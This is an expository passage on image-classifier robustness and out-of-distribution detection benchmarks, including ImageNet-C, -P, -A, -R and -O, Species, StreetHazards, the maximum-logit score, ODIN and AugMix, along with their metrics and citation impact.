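The test anomalies may not have been entirely unfamiliar after this training, since a large, varied set of web pictures probably includes some scenes and textures, even if it contains none of the exact test images. The best evidence that the training also helps detect anomalies unlike the training outliers comes from a classifier of house numbers. Its outliers were natural photographs, yet its AUROC on icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. However, the high baseline left little room for improvement.

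Outlier Exposure also helped detectors that estimate how probable an image is. A leading model of this kind, trained on CIFAR-10, usually assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, although in principle it should assign low probability to anything unlike its training data. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Outlier Exposure raised it to 75.8%.

Unlike the baseline, the method needs outliers and further training. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) report in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that the method's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, although it had worked at 64 × 64.

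### More classes and the maximum logit

Most of the early tests used small images and few classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that the MSP becomes unreliable when a classifier has to choose among hundreds or thousands of classes, some of which look almost the same. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for Norfolk terriers and Norwich terriers. Given a photograph of one of these dogs, a classifier may assign nearly all its probability to the two breeds but split it between them. The resulting low MSP makes an ordinary photograph look like an anomaly.

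"Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings" proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit as the score. Suppose a classifier has the classes Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier and candle. A clear photograph of a terrier gets the logits 10, 10 and 0, and an unfamiliar object gets 1, 0 and 4. The largest softmax probability is about 0.50 for the terrier and 0.94 for the unfamiliar object, so a test based on it would wrongly rank the terrier as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The largest logits are 10 and 4, which rank the two inputs correctly.

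| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1, 0, 4 | 0.94 | 4 |

The MSP wrongly ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar, while the maximum logit ranks the two objects correctly. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would not change the MSP. The maximum logit reflects their overall size, which may be informative if familiar features produce large logits.

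In an early version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was almost the same for the MSP (90.08%) and the maximum logit (90.22%). With a network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, the maximum logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 84.6% to 87.2% in the final version. They argued that small tests had hidden the formula's value, and did not claim that it was a mathematical advance.

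These averages need careful reading because several of the five sets of anomalies they cover are artificial. The maximum logit raised the scene classifier's AUROC most on computer-generated blobs, from 72% to 98%. It raised the AUROC only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scenes from classes the classifier had never learned, which seem closest to what such a classifier would encounter in use.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* contains a similar result for a network trained on ImageNet. Switching to the maximum logit raised the network's detection score on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R from 80.5 to 86.7. On new classes, the score rose only from 80.2 to 80.3 on an easier set and from 75.0 to 75.1 on a harder one. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from flagging familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, which some researchers consider a mistake. Not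 every network fitted this pattern, and one gained about five points on the easier set of new classes.

The maximum logit has a clearer advantage when a picture can have several correct labels, such as a street scene with a car, a dog and a person. The softmax suits this task badly because its probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one correct label lowers the total left for the others. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of such pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.2% for the MSP and 90.9% for the maximum logit.

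### Species

By 2021 some researchers were reporting that vision transformers, a newer network design, made out-of-distribution detection almost trivial. Engineers had first trained these networks on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with roughly 22,000 classes, and then tested them on telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the networks had already been trained on many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects.

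The 2022 version of the paper introduced Species, a test set of more than 700,000 images from iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of living things. The images show over a thousand species, in ten groups such as fungi, fish and insects, and none of the species belongs to an ImageNet-21K class. New species are a sensible source of anomalies because iNaturalist has no pictures of more than half of all known species.

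The results were poor for every network. Averaged over the ten groups, the MSP reached an AUROC of 54.6% with a conventional network and 53.7% with a vision transformer, so the newer design was no better. The maximum logit reached 63.2% and 61.9%. On amphibians, the conventional network got 40.1% with the MSP, so it was usually more confident about unknown amphibians than about familiar test images. The paper describes the maximum logit as better on every group for all three networks tested, but its table has two exceptions, both for mammals.

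### StreetHazards

The tests described so far treat a whole image as either familiar or unfamiliar. A driverless car is more likely to encounter an ordinary street with one strange object in it, and it helps to know where the object is. Earlier datasets contained photographs with such objects pasted in. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that a detector could succeed on these by spotting signs of editing, such as mismatched lighting and sharp edges.

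StreetHazards uses images from a driving simulator, so that the software can draw each object with the right light, shadows and weather. It has three simulated towns for training, a fourth for validation and two more for testing. The network learns to assign each pixel to one of 12 classes, such as road, pedestrian or building. The 1,500 test images also contain objects from a set of 250 models, including bathtubs, helicopters and dinosaurs. The sizes and positions of these objects are not always realistic, so the test may be a poor guide to how often a real car would need the detector.

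Each pixel gets its own anomaly score. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the MSP, and lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5%. Even with the maximum logit, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels meant flagging about a quarter of the ordinary ones. AUPR was only 10.6%, partly because so few of the pixels are anomalous. Many false alarms fell along the outlines of ordinary objects, where the network's prediction is split between two classes. The maximum logit produces fewer of these false alarms, possibly because one class's logit rises as the other's falls, so the larger of the two stays about the same.

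Hendrycks and colleagues paired StreetHazards with a set of real driving photographs in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains were the anomalies. They removed every image containing any of these from the training data. The maximum logit also did better on the photographs, with an AUROC of 92.6% against 87.7%.

### ImageNet-O

Many tests for ImageNet classifiers used anomalies that were easy to detect, such as textures, scenes and computer-generated blobs. These differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides the objects they show, so a detector may be able to identify them by their overall look alone. *Natural Adversarial Examples* introduced ImageNet-O, a harder test in which the objects are new but the style of photograph is the same.

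Hendrycks and colleagues started from the full ImageNet collection and removed every image from the 1,000 contest classes. From the rest, they kept the images that ResNet-50, a widely used network, confidently assigned to a contest class, then picked out clear examples by hand. The test compares the resulting 2,000 images with ordinary photographs from 200 of the contest classes. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which belongs to none of the contest classes but looks somewhat like one of them, triceratops.

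Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by AUPR. The test combined 2,000 anomalies with 10,000 validation photographs, 50 from each of the 200 classes, so guessing would score about 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, which was almost guaranteed because they had selected the anomalies to fool it. The other networks' results are more informative, since they also did badly and so shared the weakness. A ResNet with three times as many layers scored 18.0%, and the best network tested, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%.

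On ImageNet-O, the maximum logit did slightly worse than the MSP across more than ten networks. The selection of images may partly explain this, because an image that gets a high MSP from one network will often get a large maximum logit from a similar one. ImageNet-O could also overstate the performance of detectors that work on a quite different principle, because the selection did not remove images that are easy for them.

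Hendrycks and colleagues advised training only on the 1,000 contest classes before testing on ImageNet-O, because the test is trivial for a network trained on the full ImageNet collection. This condition is easy to meet when training a network from scratch on ImageNet, but much harder to check for a model trained on web-scale data, which may include many pictures of the objects in ImageNet-O.

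## The tests for corrupted, redrawn and hard images

An engineer may want a classifier to keep labeling a blurred photograph of a dog as "dog" rather than flag the image. Between 2018 and 2020, Hendrycks and several groups of co-authors built four test sets that measure how well ImageNet classifiers label images that differ from ImageNet's training photographs. All four sets use ImageNet labels. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P contain ImageNet photographs distorted by software. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

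### How ImageNet-C is made

To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage to a photograph, in four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
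| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each program has five severity settings, from barely noticeable damage to damage that nearly destroys the picture. This gives 75 corrupted copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million test images. Some of the damage also varies at random. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

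Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image also has slight JPEG damage. A network that handles compression badly may therefore lose a little accuracy on all 15 corruption types, which makes the types less separate than they look. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Because of the JPEG compression, they ran corruptions both from saved files and freshly computed in memory. The dataset's instructions, as reproduced by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend the saved files so that everyone tests on identical images.

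The main rule is that researchers should not train a network on the 15 test corruptions, and if they do, they should say so. They may train it on ImageNet and any other dataset, with the usual cropping and mirroring and even with other distortions such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this rule to test whether networks can cope with distortions they have never seen, as people easily do with a new Instagram filter.

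Taori and colleagues found that a network trained on one corruption generally becomes robust to that corruption but not to others. One model they tested, which had trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1% of accuracy when they altered the saturation of the test images, while an ordinary model lost 12%. Testing a model on a corruption it trained on reveals little about how it handles unfamiliar ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra corruption per group for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

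### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

The score starts from a network's error rate $E_{s,c}$ on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The corruption error of a network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

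and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a low mCE simply because it is good at classifying images of any kind. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)},$$

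where $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on the original images. The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

With Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50 (2015) misclassifies about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is the ratio of these rates, 70.9/88.6, or 80%. On the original images, the error rates are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, so noise adds 45.1 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 47.0 to ResNet-50's. The relative corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 47.0/45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 is therefore better than AlexNet at classifying noisy images, although its error rate rises slightly more when noise is added.

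The same calculation gives quite different results for other corruptions:

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error (approx.) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80% | 104% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77% | 132% |

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also determines how much each corruption counts. Cutting a model's error rate by one point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, where AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would work. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the same formula, with 49 corruption types, for models that answer questions about images. Its reference is whichever tested model was least accurate on undamaged images, so it differs between the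 study's two question sets. mCE scores are comparable only if they use the same reference and the same corruptions.

The mean corruption error (mCE) also does not predict how often a classifier will fail in a particular camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. But nobody knows those frequencies, and the mCE gives frost on the lens the same weight as JPEG compression.

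### From AlexNet to ResNet-50 and beyond

Hendrycks and Dietterich's first results cover networks that had trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Error on original images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
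| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. The published figures imply that AlexNet got about 79% of the corrupted images wrong on average and ResNet-50 about 61%, an improvement of 18 points. ResNet-50 was 20 points better on the original images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had raised accuracy in general but had barely changed robustness to corruption in itself.

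That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, so one could also compare the share of correct answers each model kept. By the same figures, AlexNet kept about 37% of its correct answers on corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 51%, which looks like real progress. Neither measure is obviously right. Taori and colleagues later proposed a third, effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under a shift with what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

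The finding also does not extend beyond ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original images but still had a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50, yet its mCE was 8.5 points lower. Larger versions of these newer designs did better still. So even in 2019, corruption robustness did not simply follow ordinary accuracy, although the paper's abstract mentions only the negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet.

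Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried several fixes on ResNet-50, and one failure shows why they wanted many corruption types. Running a standard noise-removal program on every image before classifying it raised the mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspected that the program also removed fine detail from images that had no noise, which hurt results on the other corruptions more than it helped on noise. A test with noise alone might have made the program look like an improvement. Evening out each image's local contrast and briefly retraining the network on the results was simpler and lowered the mCE to 74.5%.

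An average over 15 corruption types can still improve mainly because of gains on a few of them. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions, and its mCE fell to 68.3%. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from the three noise types in the test, while the scores for fog and brightness did not change. The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on similar ones, so readers need the 15 separate scores to see what a method has achieved.

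All of these networks are now old. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a newer set of distortions and argues that ImageNet-C may no longer be hard enough to test modern models rigorously.

### ImageNet-P and changing answers

ImageNet-P measures whether a classifier keeps the same label when an image changes slightly, as it should when a camera moves by a pixel between video frames. It replaced Icons-50, a dataset that tests classifiers on new styles of familiar objects. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) had presented Icons-50 alongside ImageNet-C.

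For each validation image, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of small change. In a translation sequence, for instance, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. Others rotate, tilt or rescale the picture, change its brightness, or add a little blur, snow or noise. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's top answer changes:

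$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } a_{i,t} \neq a_{i,t-1}}{m(n-1)},$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the top answer for frame $t$ of sequence $i$, $m$ is the number of sequences with a given perturbation, and $n$ is the number of frames in each, so that there are $m(n-1)$ steps in all. In the noise sequences, successive frames have unrelated noise, so the comparison is with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate.

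On sequences that gradually rescaled the picture, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or four or five times over 30 steps. Dividing this by AlexNet's 23.5% gives the ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. Rescaling was one of the harder cases. When only the brightness changed, the ResNet-18's prediction changed at about 4% of steps.

The formula for the flip rate doesn't use the correct labels. A classifier that answered "dog" to everything would have a perfect flip rate of zero, and a change from a wrong answer to the right one counts against the classifier. Flip rates are therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

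Stability and resistance to corruption were partly separate. VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported that batch normalisation improved VGG-19's mCE but made it less stable. Their tables show this loss of stability only on a second measure, which tracks how much a classifier's ranked list of its five best guesses changes from frame to frame. By the flip rate, batch normalisation made VGG-19 slightly more stable. In another experiment, they found that an adversarial defence that other researchers had already broken reduced flips by 41% on a version of the test with small images, so a method that fails against an attacker can apparently still help with ordinary variation.

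### How ImageNet-A selects its photographs

Fog added by software may not closely resemble real fog. ImageNet-A instead uses unmodified real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built it in the same project as ImageNet-O, chose 200 ImageNet classes for which errors would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out overlapping classes, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and objects that had changed a lot since 2012, such as the iPod.

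The selection then had four steps. The numbers show how many dragonfly photographs were left after each:

1. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs that users had already labelled, from iNaturalist, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They found 81,413 dragonflies on iNaturalist.
2. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten different crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, the photograph was out. This left 8,925.
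3. To stop a few common mistakes from dominating, they kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. This left 1,452.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them. They chose 80, and could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

The finished test has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students classified about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

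Those classifiers did poorly on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, got 2.2% right, compared with 0.5% for guessing. AlexNet got 1.8%, DenseNet-121 got 2.2% and the much deeper ResNet-152 got 6.1%. The best network in the paper, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, got 28.2%.

As with ImageNet-O, the informative scores come from networks that were not used to filter the images, and they again suggest shared weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues described several of these weaknesses after looking through tens of thousands of candidate images. Networks often relied on backgrounds, and associated snow with shovels and wood with nails. In one video of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from frame to frame between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

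The weaknesses were also hard to fix by training directly on the hard images. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the ImageNet-A photographs and tested it on the rest, it still got less than 2% right.

Some of the difficulty of ImageNet-A lies in how its photographs are framed. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that classifying zoomed versions of each picture raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.4% to 11.7%, although the same procedure lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by a point. Presumably the network could recognise some of the objects, but not at the size or position in which they appeared, which is a different weakness from being unable to recognise them at all. Most of the photographs remained too hard for the network at any zoom.

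### What the selection does to later scores

ResNet-50's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A measures its performance on the small share of web photographs that the builders kept for their difficulty, not on web photographs in general. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs, for example, because at least one of the two networks got a crop right or came close.

The filter also affects how scores rise as models improve. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary photographs and found a sharp bend at the level of ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The same improvement came with about 1.1 points on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt without such a filter.

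Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the filtering. A plausible explanation is that weaker networks tend to fail wherever ResNet-50 fails, so they can classify almost none of the images left after filtering. A somewhat better network avoids some of ResNet-50's mistakes, and because the test consists entirely of images ResNet-50 got wrong, a modest general improvement produces a large jump in score. The pattern held for many more models. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many of the models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored close to zero, and above that level the scores climbed rapidly.

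The same thing had already happened with SWAG, a language test of common-sense inference whose makers had also filtered the questions against existing models. The best model at publication scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues cite this as further evidence that such filtering can produce tests that are hard only for one existing class of models.

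This makes ImageNet-A a poor gauge of how fast robustness is improving. A rise in accuracy from 2% to 30% may reflect only a few points of ordinary progress. The test is better suited to comparing models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, though it may still put networks that closely resemble ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. It does show that in 2019 people could classify a large collection of clear, natural photographs that standard networks could not.

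### How ImageNet-R collects its renditions

ImageNet's organisers told the workers who checked its images to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Networks trained on ImageNet therefore had little chance to learn what a cartoon lighthouse looks like, while people recognise objects in line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built ImageNet-R from the kinds of images that ImageNet had excluded.

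The team searched mainly on Flickr, combining the name of a class with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "graffiti", "sculpture", "tattoo" or "video game". From the results of a search such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid online workers selected the pictures that were renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then removed pictures with a wrong label or more than one correct label. The team also added line drawings from an earlier dataset, after discarding mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class.

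ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. The team chose a different set of classes from ImageNet-A's, partly based on how easy renditions were to find. Renditions of strawberries, for example, are easier to find than renditions of radiators. The team also avoided a few classes, such as "triceratops", for which ImageNet already contained many renditions despite its rule against them.

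Hendrycks and colleagues measured the baseline gap in error rates between ordinary ImageNet images and renditions of the same 200 classes. Using the same classes avoids a gap that could come partly from one set having harder classes. ResNet-50 got 7.9% of the ordinary images wrong and 63.9% of the renditions, a difference of 56 points. The 7.9% is much lower than ResNet-50's usual ImageNet error of 23.9% because there are fewer classes to confuse.

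ImageNet-R's images were chosen without using a network, unlike ImageNet-A's, so the 63.9% is a fairer measure of how ResNet-50 does on such renditions. For the same reason, later models' scores should not jump merely because they avoid ResNet-50's particular mistakes. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison and found that accuracy on it broadly followed the trends they had seen on other unfiltered sets of natural images.

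The gap is harder to interpret for models trained on more than ImageNet. ResNeXt-101, a large network, had an error rate of 57.5% on the renditions when trained on ImageNet alone, and 24.2% when first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. People post a lot of art on Instagram, and nobody had excluded it from the training data, as ImageNet's organisers had from theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network without examining those pictures. Taori and colleagues raised the same doubt and asked the researchers who had trained on the Instagram pictures how many renditions they contained, but had not received an answer when they published.

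## Traces of use: citations, new methods and model reports

When researchers use a benchmark, they leave public traces such as citations, papers on new methods, and scores in reports on new models. These traces can show that people used the benchmark and sometimes what they used it for. They are weaker evidence that anyone built a different model because of it.

### Citations

The ImageNet-C paper has 4,051 citations in an undated online list titled *International Conference on Learning Representations*, after one of the main machine learning conferences (ICLR). The count is no later than about March 2026, so the paper had averaged very roughly 580 citations a year since 2019. That average doesn't show whether interest was rising or falling. In the same list, the paper that introduced vision transformers for image recognition has 57,099 citations, and a well-known paper on why language models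 produce repetitive text has 3,868. The ImageNet-C paper is twelfth of the twenty papers listed, but that rank means little because the list omits some highly cited papers.

Comparing papers from the same conference and year is fairer, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR Papers (2026-03 Version)* (2026) ranks the ImageNet-C paper sixth for 2019. It is just below DARTS, a method for designing networks automatically, and just above the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that large networks contain small trainable ones. GLUE, a set of language tests, is third, so ImageNet-C was not the highest-ranked benchmark that year. Paper Digest bases these rankings on citations in research papers and granted patents, according to its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026).

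The later papers ranked nearly as high. Paper Digest ranks the ImageNet-A paper 11th in *Most Influential CVPR 2021 Paper* (2026) and the ImageNet-R paper 10th in *Most Influential ICCV 2021 Paper* (2026). CVPR and ICCV are the two leading computer vision conferences. Paper Digest also ranks the paper that introduced the maximum logit 13th at ICML 2022, another large machine learning conference.

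Citation counts can differ widely between indexes. AMiner lists 1,165 citations for the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that introduced ImageNet-A, while Scinapse lists only 311. One possible reason is that some indexes combine citations of the preprint and the conference version, and others don't. The two counts may also date from different times. Either way, comparing two papers' counts makes sense only within one index.

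Hendrycks's fame may also have helped. He was the first author of papers in Paper Digest's top 15 for ICLR in three consecutive years, and people who know one benchmark by an author are more likely to notice the next. But the ImageNet-C paper impressed its reviewers before this could have had much effect. It received a 7 and two 9s, and its average of 8.33 was the joint third highest of the 1,579 submissions that year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ICLR2019 OpenReviewData*. Three reviewers are a small sample, though, and the organisers gave the paper a poster rather than a talk.

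These numbers don't separate passing citations from real use, because a citation index counts each as one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made both kinds. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" once, in their introduction, for the point that classifiers should be aware of their uncertainty about new kinds of inputs. Their paper would have been much the same without that sentence. They also cited Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, and they adopted its test setting, started from its score and compared every result with it.

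### ODIN

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, works on an already trained classifier and flags an image if the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is too low, as the baseline does. ODIN makes two changes before computing the MSP.

The first is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues often used $T = 1000$, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal but can change which of two images has the higher top probability.

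The invented terrier example from the discussion of the maximum logit shows how. The logits are 10, 10 and 0 for the terrier and 1, 0 and 4 for the unfamiliar object, so the ordinary softmax wrongly gives the unfamiliar object the higher top probability. At $T = 1000$ the order is correct, with top probabilities of 0.33444 for the terrier and 0.33411 for the unfamiliar object. The gap is tiny, but a threshold between the two values can still separate them. The order changes because the score at this temperature depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the average logit, which is 3.3 for the terrier and 2.3 for the unfamiliar object.

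The second change is to the image itself. ODIN calculates how each pixel affects the top probability, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's top class and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. This reverses a well-known way of attacking classifiers, in which someone moves the pixels so as to lower the probability of the correct class. Liang and colleagues found that the step can raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

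They reported the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. (This is also called FPR95, but it is not the FPR95 in the Outlier Exposure results, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged.) The unfamiliar images in these examples come from Tiny ImageNet, except in the last row:

| Network | Training data | Unfamiliar images | Missed, MSP | Missed, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
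|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |

The abstract gives the result in the first row, which is among the best. The gain was much smaller for the Wide ResNet, another standard network. Results also depended on how the test images were prepared. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ODIN missed 17.3% of Tiny ImageNet pictures when Liang and colleagues cut small patches out of them, and 44.3% when they shrank the whole pictures. They suggested that patches are easier to detect because they lack the overall layout of a normal photograph. ODIN improved AUROC and the miss rate for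 every network and pair of datasets. Liang and colleagues wrote that it improved performance in every case, but on one version of AUPR it did slightly worse than the baseline in two cases.

ODIN is good evidence that the 2016 paper led other people to develop a new method, because none of ODIN's inventors had worked on the baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel had offered the baseline as a simple starting point, but ODIN's inventors described it as the state of the art, so it probably had little competition. The score also determined part of ODIN's design. For each set of unfamiliar images, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 and tried ten temperatures with 21 step sizes, then kept the combination that missed the fewest unfamiliar images. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to make little difference.

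*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the maximum softmax probability baseline first among nine notable detection methods. Of the eight later methods, ODIN, Outlier Exposure and a method that gives the classifier an extra training task kept that probability as their score, while the other five replaced or altered it. One of those five, by Kimin Lee and colleagues, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class. Paper Digest ranks their paper eighth at NeurIPS 2018.

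That list is not an independent measure of influence, because Hendrycks and Yixuan Li, one of ODIN's inventors, both helped write the survey and between them co-wrote six of the eight successors. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, says that detection papers frequently use the baseline, but Hendrycks invented that baseline. ODIN and Lee's paper are better evidence, since both came from other groups and each ranks in the top ten for its conference and year.

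### AugMix

AugMix is a way of training image classifiers so that they cope better with corruptions they have not seen. It works on ordinary training photographs:

1. Make three copies of a photograph and put each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colours.
2. Average the three results, with random weights that add up to one.
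3. Blend this average with the original photograph, again in random proportions.

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Mixing the results with the original keeps the object visible while adding a lot of variety.

AugMix also adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network for giving different answers to versions of the same photograph. The network classifies the original and two AugMix versions, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. With $M$ as their average, the penalty is

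$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \sum_{k} p_{j,k} \log\frac{p_{j,k}}{M_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. If all three agree, the penalty is zero. Suppose that a classifier of cats and dogs gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one version and 0.6 on the other. The average is 0.8 and the penalty is about 0.06. To lower it, the network has to rely less on whatever the distortion changed.

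AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C by roughly 12 points, and it more than halved the error of common networks on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The paper's own summary, as reproduced by Paper Digest, describes the results as state of the art on robustness to data shifts. Paper Digest ranks the paper 12th at ICLR 2020.

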